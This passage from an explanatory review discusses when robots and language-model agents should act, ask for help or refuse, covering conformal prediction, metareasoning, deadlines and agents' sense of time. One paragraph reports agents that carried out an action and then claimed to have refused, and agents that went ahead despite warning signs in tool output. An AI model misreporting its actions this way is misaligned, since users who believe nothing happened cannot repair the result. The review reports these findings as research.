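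The robot gains from going to look because it can turn back at the door. Similarly, when another task has a reversible part and an irreversible part, an agent should do the reversible part first and use what it learns to decide about the rest. Lin and colleagues point out that handing a task over is most useful before the agent has committed itself, and can become less useful as side effects build up.

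In an example from *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to cancel an outbound flight and book a window seat on the next departure. Several models cancelled the flight, then discovered that the new booking was impossible and told the user. They could have avoided this by looking up the next departure before cancelling.

Their test contains 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks in simulated software environments. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and should refuse or ask for clarification on the other. An agent scores only if it gets both right, so always acting and always refusing both score zero, and choosing at random whether to act scores at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. On average, the models were right on 81% of the tasks they should have completed and 59% of those they shouldn't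 have.

The agents did best when a tool they needed didn't exist (67% of pairs) and worst when their sources contradicted each other (28%). Some problems appeared only after work had begun, and in 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent had already received the warning sign in a tool's output and gone ahead anyway.

Liu and colleagues also found that models were no more careful when a task would change something. Of the tasks that should have been refused, the models refused in words on 63% of those that involved changes and 62% of those that only involved reporting information. They conclude that the risk of irreversible harm doesn't affect the models' caution, though their comparison includes some changes that are easy to reverse, such as creating a file. Still, a model that took account of C should have refused more often when it could do damage.

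In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those where the agent should have held back, it carried out the action and then claimed to have refused. With GPT-5.1, this happened in about 10% of the runs that involved changes. This is worse than an ordinary failure, because a user who believes nothing happened won't try to repair the result.

### Asking often enough to reach a target

An agent can also decide when to ask without values for B, C and R. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), the user chooses a target success rate. The system, KnowNo, then uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to work out how often the robot must ask to reach that rate. In one example, a person tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two on the counter, one plastic and one metal.

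1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, such as "put the plastic bowl in the microwave". The system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a confidence score.
3. The system keeps every option that scores above a cut-off. These form the prediction set.
4. If the set contains one option, the robot does it. Otherwise, it shows the set to a person, who chooses an option or stops the robot if the right one isn't there.

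The system sets the cut-off using practice scenarios in which someone has marked the right answer. Suppose there are 99 scenarios and the target is 90%. The system ranks the scores that the model gave to the right answers and uses the 90th highest, say 15%, as the cut-off. A new scenario of the same kind is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so its right answer has at least a 90% chance of scoring 15% or more. If the model gives the plastic bowl 60% and the metal bowl 25%, both enter the set and the robot asks. Ren and colleagues used 400 practice scenarios and a slightly lower cut-off, to be 99% sure that their particular set of scenarios would meet the target.

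For a task with several steps, the system ranks each practice task by the lowest score among its right answers. The guarantee then covers the whole sequence of steps.

The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is poorly calibrated, which is a big advantage because language models are overconfident. A model with poor scores gets a lower cut-off and larger sets, so the robot asks more often. In the kitchen scenarios, the robot needed help 67% of the time with PaLM-2L and 86% with GPT-3.5. It met the target for choosing the right plan with both models.

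But the guarantee does have conditions. New scenarios must come from the same distribution as the practice ones, the text given to the model must describe the objects correctly, the person must answer correctly, and the robot must be able to carry out the chosen step. These are the results from two tests on real robots:

| Test | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with a request for help | Task completed without help |
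|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% | 38% |
| Office kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% | 51% |

The kitchen robot had the right plan often enough but completed the task in only 76% of trials, 9 points below the target. Asking a person which bowl to use can't improve its grip. Similarly, the hospital robot would still have no key even if the nurse told it exactly which dressings she wants.

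The guarantee is also an average over all scenarios, so a robot could meet an 85% target while getting most of the rare, dangerous requests wrong. The method counts heating the wrong plastic bowl and heating the metal one as equal errors, so anyone who cares about the difference still has to consider C when choosing the target.

### Fewer questions and better ones

Later systems try to reduce the number of questions or remove the assumption that the robot can carry out its plan. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) trained a small language model to produce smaller prediction sets. The model controlled a simulated robot on a grid, with a target of 95%. Before training, it asked for help at every step. Ordinary training on correct plans reduced this to 12.7% of steps, and adding a penalty for sets with more than one option reduced it to 9.7%. Most of the improvement therefore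 came from making the model better at the task. The success rate with help was 98.7% with or without the penalty.

The model still met its target when the grid and the objects changed, with 98.1% success over 80 scenarios. The guarantee doesn't cover such a change, so this result is encouraging but is only weak evidence of how the model would perform under a different one.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, combine conformal prediction with simulation. Their robot generates several possible movements and runs each one in a learned world model. A vision-language model describes the predicted outcomes in words and judges which of them match the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. The prediction set then determines what the robot does:

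- *One movement:* carry it out.
- *More than one option:* ask the person what they meant.
- *Only "none of the above":* ask the person to correct the movement, and use the correction for further training.

This separates cases where it's unclear which dressings the nurse wants from cases where that's clear but the robot can't lift them. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over earlier methods that don't calibrate the judge. But if the system's world model shows a successful grasp where the real one would fail, as the models in *World Models Dream of Success* often did, the robot may find a single good option and act on it.

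*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead sets the threshold for asking by running whole tasks and checking whether they succeed, so failures of movement count as well as failures of understanding.

More asking brings smaller and smaller gains. *ENCP* (2026) tested this with a simulated agent that follows spoken-style directions through buildings:

| How often the agent asked | Success |
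|---|---|
| Never | 71.2% |
| 6.4% | 76.9% |
| 32.3% | 91.1% |
| 68.7% | 98.8% |

Raising the request rate from 32% to 69% added less than 8 points to the success rate. The requests in this test went to the simulator, which always answered correctly and could not tire. With real people answering, the success rate in the last row would probably be lower and the requests more of a burden.

Huang and colleagues used their success estimates to decide when a robot policy should ask for help by briefly handing over to a stronger policy. With help in 10% of 300 simulated runs, success rose from 88.7% to 94.7%. They set the confidence threshold for asking by ranking the same test runs, so a robot that had to fix the threshold in advance might do slightly worse.

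### How people respond to a robot that expects to fail

Asking and refusing both affect whether people want to use the robot again. In *Toward Competent Robot Apprentices* (2024), Thierauf, Law and colleagues built on Frasca and Scheutz's system and tested how people react to different ways of handling a failure.

One robot keeps separate records of how its actions turn out when it is working normally, when its gripper is jammed and when its motors have lost power. If its latest results fit one of the fault records better than the normal one, it switches to that record. For example, after the gripper failed to close once, the robot lowered its estimated chance of successfully grabbing the top of a gearbox from 0.99 to 0 without trying it. It can then look for another action with the same result, such as hooking the caddy from below instead of gripping it. This works only for faults that the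 robot has already recorded.

In the study, 20 people watched videos online. The first showed a researcher jamming the robot's gripper, so the participants knew what was wrong. They then watched five versions of the robot respond to the instruction "pick up the caddy" and answered six questions about each on a scale from 1 to 7. The average of the six answers measured how willing a participant was to rely on that version.

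| Robot | What it did | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| A | Failed and said nothing about it | 2.33 |
| B | Failed, then said that it couldn't pick up the caddy | 2.73 |
| C | Failed, then said that its gripper was jammed | 3.82 |
| D | Said beforehand that it didn't think it could pick up, then scooped the caddy when told to | 4.01 |
| E | Said that it couldn't pick up but could scoop, and did so | 4.53 |

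People trusted robots C, D and E significantly more than A and B. Trust did not differ significantly among C, D and E, or between A and B. For each of ease of operation, proactivity, interaction and understanding, participants ranked E first, followed by D, C, B and A.

B and C give the clearest evidence that explanations matter. Both tried and failed, and only the stated reason differed, yet C scored over a point higher. The study doesn't show that people prefer a warning beforehand to an explanation afterwards. D scored only slightly higher than C, and D also got the caddy off the table, which would raise any robot's score.

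The study was also small, and participants watched videos rather than relying on the robot themselves. Everyone saw robot A first, so later robots may have benefited from the comparison. Every explanation was correct, so the results don't show how people would react to a robot that blamed the wrong part or refused a task it could have done. None of the five robots simply refused and did nothing more about the problem.

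Robot E also changed the instruction without waiting for permission. That was fine with a caddy on a table, but if scooping might spill medicine, the robot should propose it and wait for the nurse to agree. The nurse may know a reason not to do it that the robot's estimate doesn't include.

### What a refusal should say

Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) argue that the way a robot phrases a refusal matters as well as the decision to refuse. For the storeroom errand, a useful refusal might be:

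"I haven't left the ward. There's about a one in four chance the storeroom is locked, and I have no key. If you confirm it's open, I'll go, and I'll have about an 80% chance of success. The porter has a key and could go instead. If you tell me it's urgent, I'll reconsider."

It begins with what the robot has and hasn't done, which would prevent the false reassurance that Liu and colleagues found. It gives the reason and names a fact that would change the decision, as "no support ahead" did for the Nao. It also offers an alternative, as robot E did.

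The robot should say "I can't" only when that is true. Here it could go and would probably succeed, but it has judged the risk too high to take if refusing does no harm. If it told the nurse that it couldn't do the errand, she would have no reason to mention that the patient's wound is open. Once the robot knows about the wound, the same 60% chance of success is high enough for it to go.

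## How long should it go on simulating when time is short?

With a 60% chance of fetching the dressings and no penalty for refusing, the hospital robot refuses. Suppose it could spend another 30 seconds simulating the errand before it answers. If the simulation showed for certain whether the errand would succeed, the robot would go only in the 60% of cases where it would succeed. Its expected score would rise from 0 to 6 points (0.6 × 10).

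Real simulations make mistakes. Say this one correctly predicts 80% of successes and 70% of failures. It then predicts success correctly in 48% of all cases and wrongly in 12%. A robot that goes whenever the simulation predicts success scores 2.4 points on average (0.48 × 10 − 0.12 × 20).

The nurse is waiting while the robot simulates. If each second of delay loses 0.1 points, 30 seconds lose 3. The value of computation is the expected improvement in the decision minus the points lost to delay, so it is +3 for the perfect simulation and −0.6 for the flawed one. The robot should run the perfect simulation and skip the flawed one, even though the flawed one would improve its decision.

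No simulation on the ward could be perfect, so the 6 points are an upper limit on what simulating can gain. When delay does this much harm, no amount of thinking is worth waiting more than a minute.

Simulating is worth more when the decision is close. If refusing loses 2 points, going and refusing are equally good at 60%, and the flawed simulation raises the expected score by 3.6 points, from −2 to 1.6, so the robot should run it in this case.

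Horvitz (2013) splits the value of a calculation in much the same way in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, a 1987 paper that went online in 2013. One part is the benefit of knowing more about the problem, such as which disease a patient has, and the other is the harm the calculation itself causes. That harm is often delay, but Horvitz also counts a doctor's difficulty in understanding the reasons for a recommendation. A rough approximation can therefore be a better choice than a complete analysis, even for someone who considers the complete analysis ideal.

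Subtracting the same number of points for every second of simulation is a simplification. Suppose the nurse needs the dressings within ten minutes, late dressings count as a failure, and the errand takes five to nine minutes, with all durations equally likely. The first minute of simulation makes no trips late, but each minute after that makes another quarter of them late. For a trip that would otherwise succeed 80% of the time, each of those later minutes lowers the expected score by 6 points (0.25 × 0.80 × 30), or 0.1 points a second.

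### Algorithms that can stop at any time

A program that gives no answer until it finishes is risky when the time available varies. *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) introduced the term "anytime algorithm" for a procedure that can pause and resume with almost no overhead, returns an answer whenever it stops, and improves its answers predictably with more time.

Repeated simulation is fairly close to an anytime algorithm, because the robot has an estimate after every run. One long simulated run isn't, and neither is a language model that reasons for a minute before writing anything the user can act on. The model could come closer by writing down a provisional answer early and revising it.

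Dean and Boddy imagine a robot beside a conveyor belt. Objects appear from behind a partition at irregular intervals, and the robot must classify each one before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot analyses an object's image, the more likely it is to be right. A performance profile describes how the quality of the answer grows with thinking time.

When several objects are on the belt, the robot has to divide its time between them. Suppose one more second would raise the chance of classifying one object correctly from 60% to 80%, or another object's chance from 85% to 90%. If the two matter equally, the robot should spend that time on the first object. Dean and Boddy show that a schedule built from such small slices can get arbitrarily close to optimal if the slices are short enough, returns diminish throughout, and the robot reacts instantly. The schedule also has to meet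 each object's deadline.

Some useful methods need to know their running time at the start and can't stop early. Zilberstein, in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, shows how best to run them in sequence when someone may interrupt at any moment. A simple sequence doubles the time at each attempt, from one second to two, four, eight and so on. If the nurse interrupts after 30 seconds, the robot is still working on its 16-second attempt but has the answer from the eight-second one. With doubling, once the first attempt is complete, the longest finished attempt has always used at least a quarter of the elapsed time.

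A robot usually has several such procedures. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys the problem of controlling them together. The hospital robot, for example, could use its last ten seconds to run more simulations or to take a better look at the corridor, which would make every later simulation more accurate.

### What more runs buy

Suppose the porter confirms that the door is open. The robot simulates the errand 15 times, and 12 runs succeed. The 95% interval for the success rate is about 0.55 to 0.93, which includes the threshold of 0.67. If the robot simulates the errand 150 times and 120 runs succeed, the interval is about 0.73 to 0.86, which is entirely above the threshold.

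The robot doesn't have to wait for 150 runs, though. If every success rate seemed equally likely beforehand, its best estimate after 12 successes in 15 runs is 13/17, or 76%, which is already high enough to go. There is about a one in six chance that the true rate in the simulation is below the threshold. Even so, learning the exact rate would raise the expected score by only about 0.33 points, because it would probably confirm the decision, and if it didn't, the rate would usually be only a little below the threshold. Since each second of delay loses 0.1 points, the robot should spend at most about three more seconds on runs.

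The closest decisions need the most runs and gain the least from them. If the observed rate stays at 80%, the interval clears the threshold after about 50 runs. If it stays at 70%, this takes about 770. At a tenth of a second per run, the delay from 770 runs would lose 7.7 points, but going ahead with a 70% chance of success is worth only 1 point more than refusing.

All these intervals describe the success rate inside the world model. More runs shrink the sampling error, which comes from having only a limited number of them. They do nothing about an error in the model itself. Suppose that the model gives 80% but the real rate is 60%:

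| Simulated runs | Typical sampling error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 points | 23 points |
| 150 | 3 points | 20 points |
| 15,000 | 0.3 points | 20 points |

After 15,000 runs, the robot's estimate would be very precise but wrong. It would set off with a predicted average gain of 4 points, but would actually lose 2 on average.

More runs won't correct a mistaken assumption either. If every run starts with an unlocked door, no number of runs will reveal that the real door is locked. Limited experience also leaves some error that more runs can't remove. If a robot draws its simulated outcomes from 25 real attempts at a grasp, 20 of them successful, the 95% interval for the real success rate is 0.61 to 0.91, and a million simulated grasps can't narrow it.

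The robot should stop repeating a simulation once the sampling error is small compared with the likely error in the model. It can make better use of any remaining time by phoning the porter, checking the camera or trying the real grasp again. Even the first few runs would have been a waste of time with the world model whose scores distinguished successes from failures no better than guessing.

### Why deciding how much to think is hard

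Metareasoning is reasoning about what to think about and for how long. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) show in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that calculating the best use of thinking time can itself be very hard, so the robot may not always be able to do it.

In one of their examples, a newspaper company has fleets of delivery trucks in three cities. It receives its orders at midnight and needs the routes by 5 a.m. Each fleet already has a default route, which computer time can improve. With five hours, the company can save at most 2.5, by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it should spend all six on the third city, which saves 4. The extra hour changes the whole schedule because work on the third city produces savings only after several hours.

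So the company can't simply give each hour to the city that would improve most in that hour. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that the general problem is NP-complete, even if the company can predict exactly how much each hour will save, so no known method solves every case quickly as the number of cities grows. The problem becomes easy when returns diminish from the start, as in Dean and Boddy's schedule, but many programs have a set-up phase during which nothing improves.

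A second example is closer to choosing which action to simulate. A robot can dig for gold, silver or copper at three different sites, or not dig. It has five units of time for tests. Testing takes two units for gold, three for silver and two for copper. Its best policy is to test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should test for gold, which is worth more. Otherwise, it should test for copper, which is worth less but is much more likely to be there. The best second test depends on the first result, so the robot can't settle on a fixed list in advance. Conitzer and Sandholm show that even choosing the first test is hard in general, although each test on its own may be trivial.

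These proofs are about the worst case as problems get larger. A robot with two storerooms and a porter to consider can compare every order of simulations instantly. The results matter more for an agent with dozens of candidate actions, each of which it could simulate to several depths.

Lin (2015) also points out in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* that choosing the best amount of planning takes computation. The agent must therefore decide how long to spend on that choice, then how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end. Finding the exact answer may also require running the planner to completion, in which case the agent would save no time.

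Lin's approximation assumes that the agent will think for one more step and then stop, and that this step will improve the plan by no more than the last one did. If the expected improvement is worth the delay, the agent thinks for that step and then repeats the calculation. Lin borrows this one-step shortcut from earlier work, including Russell and Wefald's in 1991.

The shortcut can stop too early. After 12 successes in 15 simulated errands, one more failure would lower the estimate only to 72%, so the robot would still go. It would take three failures in a row to change the decision. A rule that looks one run ahead therefore gives the next run no value, even though a quick batch of runs might be worth doing. Lin tried looking several steps ahead, but this usually made the results worse because errors in the predictions built up.

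Lin tested the method in a simulated world of 100 by 100 squares, where wind pushed an agent around as it looked for a goal. In the basic version, the agent stayed put while it was thinking. The method beat rules such as "think for *n* rounds and then go" at every cost setting tested, even when those rules used their best value of *n*. This version left a lot of room for improvement. In the tests that varied the cost of thinking, the agent's starting plan had an average cost of 1,089, compared with 104 for the best possible plan. The method helped less when there was less room for improvement.

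### Planning against a deadline

Under a hard deadline, time spent planning leaves less time for acting. In *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning*, Sung, Shperberg and colleagues (2024) describe a traveller whose bus leaves in 30 minutes. Several routes lead to the station, but the traveller doesn't know how long each one will take to travel or to plan in detail.

Their robot starts with several outline plans, which list actions such as "go to room five" but not the exact movements. At each time step, it chooses which outline to work on. In one example, it has five steps in total for planning and acting. Working out outline C always takes three steps, and the resulting movement is fast enough half the time, so C alone succeeds 50% of the time. Outlines A and B share a first action that may take only one step to work out. The best policy is to work on that shared action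 for one step, continue with A and B if the result is quick to carry out, and otherwise switch to C. This succeeds 56% of the time, because C can start one step late and still finish in time when its movement is fast.

Finding the best policy is NP-hard here too. Sung and colleagues' approximation, DP_Rerun, calculates the chance of finishing in time if the robot works on only one outline, and does this for each outline. It then gives one time step to the most promising outline, looks at the result and recalculates. The table compares it with four other methods by the share of 100 simulated attempts that met the deadline. The margins of error are up to 9 percentage points either way.

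| Method | Small problem, shared first action | Small problem, some outlines impossible | Moving between offices | Moving objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP_Rerun | 67% | 70% | 48% | 53% |
| Same calculation, done once | 35% | 33% | 43% | 47% |
| Shortest average time | 34% | 34% | 43% | 48% |
| Tree search over possible schedules | 71% | 71% | 25% | 15% |
| Take turns | 59% | 70% | 0% | 0% |

Recalculating roughly doubled the success rate in the two small problems, where a robot that stuck to its first choice could get trapped in an outline it couldn't finish. In the two larger tasks, DP_Rerun led the methods in the second and third rows by only 5 or 6 points, which could be due to chance.

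The tree search shows how too much metareasoning can hurt performance. It estimates the best schedule by trying many possible ones, and it did best on the small problems, where it had time to find a good answer. On the larger tasks, it took an average of 21 and 45 seconds and still did much worse than DP_Rerun, which needed almost no computing time on the small problems.

Choosing the outline with the shortest average time can also be a mistake. Suppose trips to a nearby storeroom take three minutes 80% of the time and 15 minutes otherwise, while trips to a distant one always take seven. The nearby trip is shorter on average, at 5.4 minutes. But if the nurse needs the dressings in ten minutes, the robot should go to the distant storeroom, because it will certainly be back in time.

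These tests were all simulations with perfect sensing and movements that always had their intended effect. The main methods also used estimates, learned from past problems, of how long planning and acting usually take. A robot in an unfamiliar building wouldn't have data from past problems there, and an error in the estimates could make it start too late.

### How far ahead should a language-model agent look?

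A language-model agent can save time by running fewer simulations or by making each one shorter. In earlier experiments with web and desktop agents, looking more than two or three steps ahead made decisions worse. In *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent chooses before each action how far to look ahead, if at all.

In the simpler version, the agent reads its instructions and the current situation and decides how many steps to simulate. A language model trained as a world model predicts what would happen over those steps. The agent checks the prediction for progress and possible problems, then chooses its real action.

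The other version learns when to look ahead. Liu and colleagues start from expert demonstrations, which show the right action but not how much lookahead it needs. For each expert action *a*\*, they choose the number of steps *k* that maximises

log P(*a*\* | current situation, *k* imagined steps) − λ*k*

The first term is larger when the imagined future makes the agent more likely to choose the expert's action. The second subtracts a fixed penalty, λ, for each imagined step. If three steps make the expert's action much more likely and a fourth adds almost nothing, the label is three. Further training rewards the agent for finishing tasks and subtracts a similar penalty. The penalty stands in for the harm of delay, so this is a learned version of the value of computation.

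The tests used text-based tasks. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, with Qwen3-8B as the agent, the simpler version completed 41% of tasks, compared with 19% for a standard agent that reasons and acts without a world model. The trained version completed 89%, compared with 82% for the best rival training method, a difference of nine tasks out of 140. The trained version's gains on simulated science experiments were smaller.

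When agents looked ahead the same number of steps before every action, success peaked at three steps, while the predicted facts became less accurate as the lookahead grew. Agents that chose the number of steps each time succeeded more often and used less computation. Liu and colleagues' agents also did better than agents that looked ahead a random number of steps, but this is weaker evidence for choosing the right number, because the random agents also lacked the review step or the later training. Removing that later training cut success from 89% to 71%, but the training teaches both how to act and when to look ahead, so the drop doesn't measure how much each skill contributes.

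None of these tasks had a deadline. Liu and colleagues counted the text the models processed, not seconds, and the penalty for each imagined step stayed the same throughout each task. An agent working to a deadline would need a penalty that rises as the deadline gets closer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs to be faster for real-time use.

### When the forecast comes too late

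An agent can start acting before it finishes simulating. Zanetti, Dal Moro and colleagues (2023), in *Implementing BDI Continual Temporal Planning for Robotic Agents*, built a system that starts on the first part of a plan while it is still working out the rest. As the robot works, the system keeps simulating the remaining actions from the latest known state to check whether each action's preconditions hold and whether the plan still reaches the goal.

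Some upcoming actions are committed, meaning the robot will carry them out whatever the simulation predicts. If the predicted failure occurs during these actions, the system can't avoid it. If the failure comes later, the system looks for a new plan that starts from the state the robot should be in after its committed actions.

Say the hospital robot is committed to its next ten seconds of movement and needs six seconds to find a new plan. It can't avoid a failure predicted four seconds ahead. If it predicts one 20 seconds ahead, it has a new plan ready four seconds before the committed movement ends. But if planning takes 12 seconds, the new plan starts from a place the robot has already left, and it has to start planning again.

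Shorter commitments make more failures avoidable, but they give the planner less time. If the robot commits to only three seconds of action at a time, a six-second search will always finish too late. The commitment's length therefore has to suit the planner's speed. Zanetti and colleagues let the user set a minimum number of committed actions. In their test, robots collected resources in a changing environment, and their system produced shorter plans on average than one that planned everything before acting.

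A committed action in this system isn't necessarily irreversible. A robot driving down a corridor could physically stop, but the design doesn't let it abandon the movement. A separate emergency stop could still prevent a collision, though the plan would fail. By contrast, once an agent has sent an email or a robot has let go of a glass, no later forecast can help.

A warning is useful only if the agent can respond before failure becomes unavoidable. ContactGuard leaves the robot time to stop, but ProbGuard's shortest warning is a hundredth of a second, in which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels only about 14 centimetres. Counting such a warning as a successful prediction overstates how much it would help.

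### When there is no time to simulate

The robot can prepare some estimates in advance. Overnight, it could simulate the errand with the door locked and unlocked, with each storeroom and at different times of day, and store the results. When the nurse asks, it looks up the closest case and answers at once. This works best for common errands with few important conditions. Because stored figures go out of date, it makes sense to store each estimate with its assumptions and use the few seconds available to check the most important assumption.

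Another option is a safe holding action, which gives the machine more time to plan without making anything worse. For a robot on the ward, this can mean standing still. For other machines, standing still uses resources and carries risk. Lin gives the example of a drone, which must use power to stay in place or let the wind move it while it plans. In one of the simulated worlds, planning and acting were both penalized about ten times as heavily at the starting point as elsewhere, and Lin's method did well by moving the agent away quickly and planning later. In another, the wind carried the agent away from the goal whenever it stopped to plan. With Lin's method, the agent occasionally got stuck there, because it drifted into squares it had no record of, had to plan again, and drifted further.

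Dean and Boddy also allow for a default reaction, which the robot carries out if its planner hasn't produced an answer in time. The default needs as much care as any other decision, because stopping is reasonable in an empty corridor but bad in a doorway that staff need for an emergency.

While it simulates, the robot may do best to start on the part of the task that it can undo. If it simulates the errand while driving towards the storeroom, the 30 seconds no longer delay the nurse, and the flawed simulation is worth its full 2.4 points before subtracting for wasted trips. It predicts failure 40% of the time, so if each abandoned trip loses 2 points, wasted trips take away 0.8 points on average and the robot still gains 1.6. If it stood on the ward to run the same simulation, it would lose 0.6 points.

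The robot can also ask for more time. The nurse may know that the patient is comfortable and that delay subtracts only 0.02 points a second. The time spent on the flawed simulation then subtracts 0.6 points instead of 3, so the simulation is worth running. But asking also takes time. If it takes five seconds, and delay otherwise subtracts 0.1 points a second, asking is better than refusing immediately only if there is at least about a 23% chance that the nurse will say the delay is harmless.

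The robot also has to plan for getting no answer. It could say, "I need 30 seconds to check whether I can do this. If you can't wait, send the porter now." The nurse can then act straight away, and the dressings can reach the patient even if she doesn't reply.

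## How does time pressure change what language-model agents do?

Suppose the nurse says, "Hurry, I need the dressings in ten minutes." The robot now has less time to simulate the errand and has to keep track of how much time is left. The word "hurry" may also make it more likely to skip a check or break a rule, even if it has plenty of time.

People tend to use "time pressure" for several problems that need different solutions. A faster computer lets the robot run more simulations, but the robot still needs a clock to know the time. Even with both, it may treat urgency as a reason to break a rule.

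### Less time to think

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) points out that most tests of language-model agents use an environment that stays still while the model reasons. In its experiments, the environment kept changing during that time, and existing methods of limiting a model's reasoning failed to balance quick reactions against planning.

*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) gives an example from Frogger, an arcade game about crossing a busy road. If the game waits for the agent to finish reasoning, the agent moves up and survives. If the game keeps going, time runs out before the same reasoning produces an action. The paper's remedy is to train agents in games that don't wait, with little time pressure at first and more later. The agent also receives new game states while it is still reasoning, so that it doesn't plan from an old one.

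More thinking can make an agent worse at a task with a deadline. *Late but Valuable* (2026) cites a test called Gaia2, in which agents set to a higher reasoning effort did worse in time-sensitive scenarios. It also cites evidence that models under time pressure can stop reasoning and give a wrong answer.

The effect of short thinking time on an agent's confidence is less clear. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) defines overconfidence separately for each reasoning budget, the number of tokens a model may use before it answers.

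Extra reasoning can increase or reduce a model's overconfidence. Suppose it raises the model's confidence from 70% to 85%. If accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, overconfidence shrinks from 10 percentage points to 5. If accuracy rises only to 65%, overconfidence grows to 20 points.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) varied the reasoning effort of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. Calibration improved where more reasoning made the answers more accurate, but got worse on hard questions where accuracy had levelled off. With more effort, o3-mini became more overconfident, while Claude's overconfidence stayed about the same.

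In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash was 6% overconfident about climate science with no reasoning and 21.3% with 384 tokens of reasoning. On a second set of scientific claims, its overconfidence rose from 15.6% to 35.6%. Overconfidence here is relative to human experts' confidence in the same claims, so the model was overstating how certain the science is and wasn't predicting its own success at a task.

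A limited search found no study that set agents a deadline and compared their advance estimates with what happened. It also found none that varied thinking time and measured how often agents checked their assumptions, asked questions or refused. BAGEN may come closest. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko describe it as testing whether agents can estimate the resources they still need and warn when a task is unlikely to finish within budget.

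The effect of a deadline on an agent's self-assessment therefore has to be inferred. If the deadline leaves time for fewer simulated runs, the sampling error will be larger. It is not known whether a language model's stated confidence would also change, or in which direction. The question-answering results suggest that a hurried agent could be less overconfident than an unhurried one, but answering a question is very different from carrying out a task.

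### Losing track of the clock

The best evidence on elapsed time comes from negotiations. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of a model bargain over a job offer, one as the hiring manager and the other as the candidate. They had to settle seven topics, including salary, holidays and the starting date. Each side had a private table of the points each option was worth and a fallback offer worth 4,500 points.

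The two agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds. To imitate speech, the program deducted a minute for every 150 words in a message. Both agents knew this rule, but neither had a clock. The main experiment used GPT-5.1-chat-latest, a version of GPT-5.1 tuned for conversation.

| What the agents were told | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
|---|---|
| The time limit, once, at the start | 4% |
| The time limit, then the seconds left at every turn | 32% |
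| The time limit, then a reminder at every turn to act with urgency | More than with the countdown |
| A limit of 5 to 9 turns, with no time limit | 98% to 100% |

The agents that failed made reasonable offers, but nobody accepted them in time. When these agents knew only the time limit, their last offers were worth an average of about 19,500 points to the two sides together, more than twice the 9,000 points from their fallback offers.

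The agents also had enough turns to reach a deal. The negotiations with a one-time deadline averaged 6.7 messages, and the same model reached a deal 99% of the time with a stated limit of five. An average message was 93 words and used up 37 seconds, so the agents could have estimated how many messages they had left.

Sehgal and colleagues interpret the comparison with turn limits cautiously, because a turn limit may make more than timekeeping easier. It also removes the choice between a long message and a short one. The urgency reminder supports their caution. It contained no information about the time left, yet it produced more deals than an exact countdown, so at least some of the problem was in acting on the deadline rather than in knowing how close it was.

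In May 2026 they tried two more approaches. One repeated the original time limit at every turn, and the other instructed the agents to work out the time left before acting. Results had shifted since the first experiments, so each test had its own comparison groups:

| Approach | Model | Limit given once | This approach | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the limit | GPT-4.1 | 40% | 47% | 68% |
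| Repeat the limit | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2% | 7% | 23% |
| Repeat the limit | GPT-5-mini | 19% | 16% | 28% |
| Work out the time left | GPT-4.1 | 43% | 56% | 70% |
| Work out the time left | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2% | 36% | 24% |
| Work out the time left | GPT-5-mini | 16% | 14% | 35% |

Working out the time left was the best method for one model and slightly worse than using no method for another. Without the simulated speaking time, working out the time left made GPT-5-mini much worse at closing deals. With a 240-second limit, it closed 98% of deals when it knew only the limit and 21% when it also had to track the time.

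Reasoning also used up negotiating time. Without a countdown, Qwen3-8B closed 31% of deals with reasoning switched off and none with it switched on. With reasoning on, it produced about 2,500 tokens before each message and averaged only two messages per negotiation. The countdown made a statistically significant difference in only five of the ten model set-ups. Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed almost no deals in any condition, so its results provide little evidence about its sense of time.

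Newer agents can check a clock, but this helps only if they check it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work on tasks for a set period. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Fable 5.1 in 4%. Given 75 seconds for one question, Fable 5.1 thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock, started counting from that point and answered after 15 minutes.

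Agents in those tests had to fill a set period, so a small overrun did no harm. It would under a deadline, and Astra ran more than 5% over in 34% of its runs. Astra was also much worse at forecasting than at keeping time. Its runtimes typically missed the requested duration by a factor of 1.18, but its forecasts of how long a task would take missed by a factor of 2.9.

An agent that simulates for a long time also has to notice that its information is getting old. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) found that agents' decisions about when to use a tool were poorly matched to how much time had passed. If the porter said an hour ago that the storeroom was open, the robot should probably ask again, but an agent with this weakness might rely on the old answer.

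### Giving an agent a simulation budget

The negotiations did not involve simulating an errand, so applying their results to simulation is an inference. Still, the results suggest that stating a time limit once and leaving the model to manage it is a poor design. Ordinary software should track the time, show the agent how much is left at each step and stop the simulation when time runs out.

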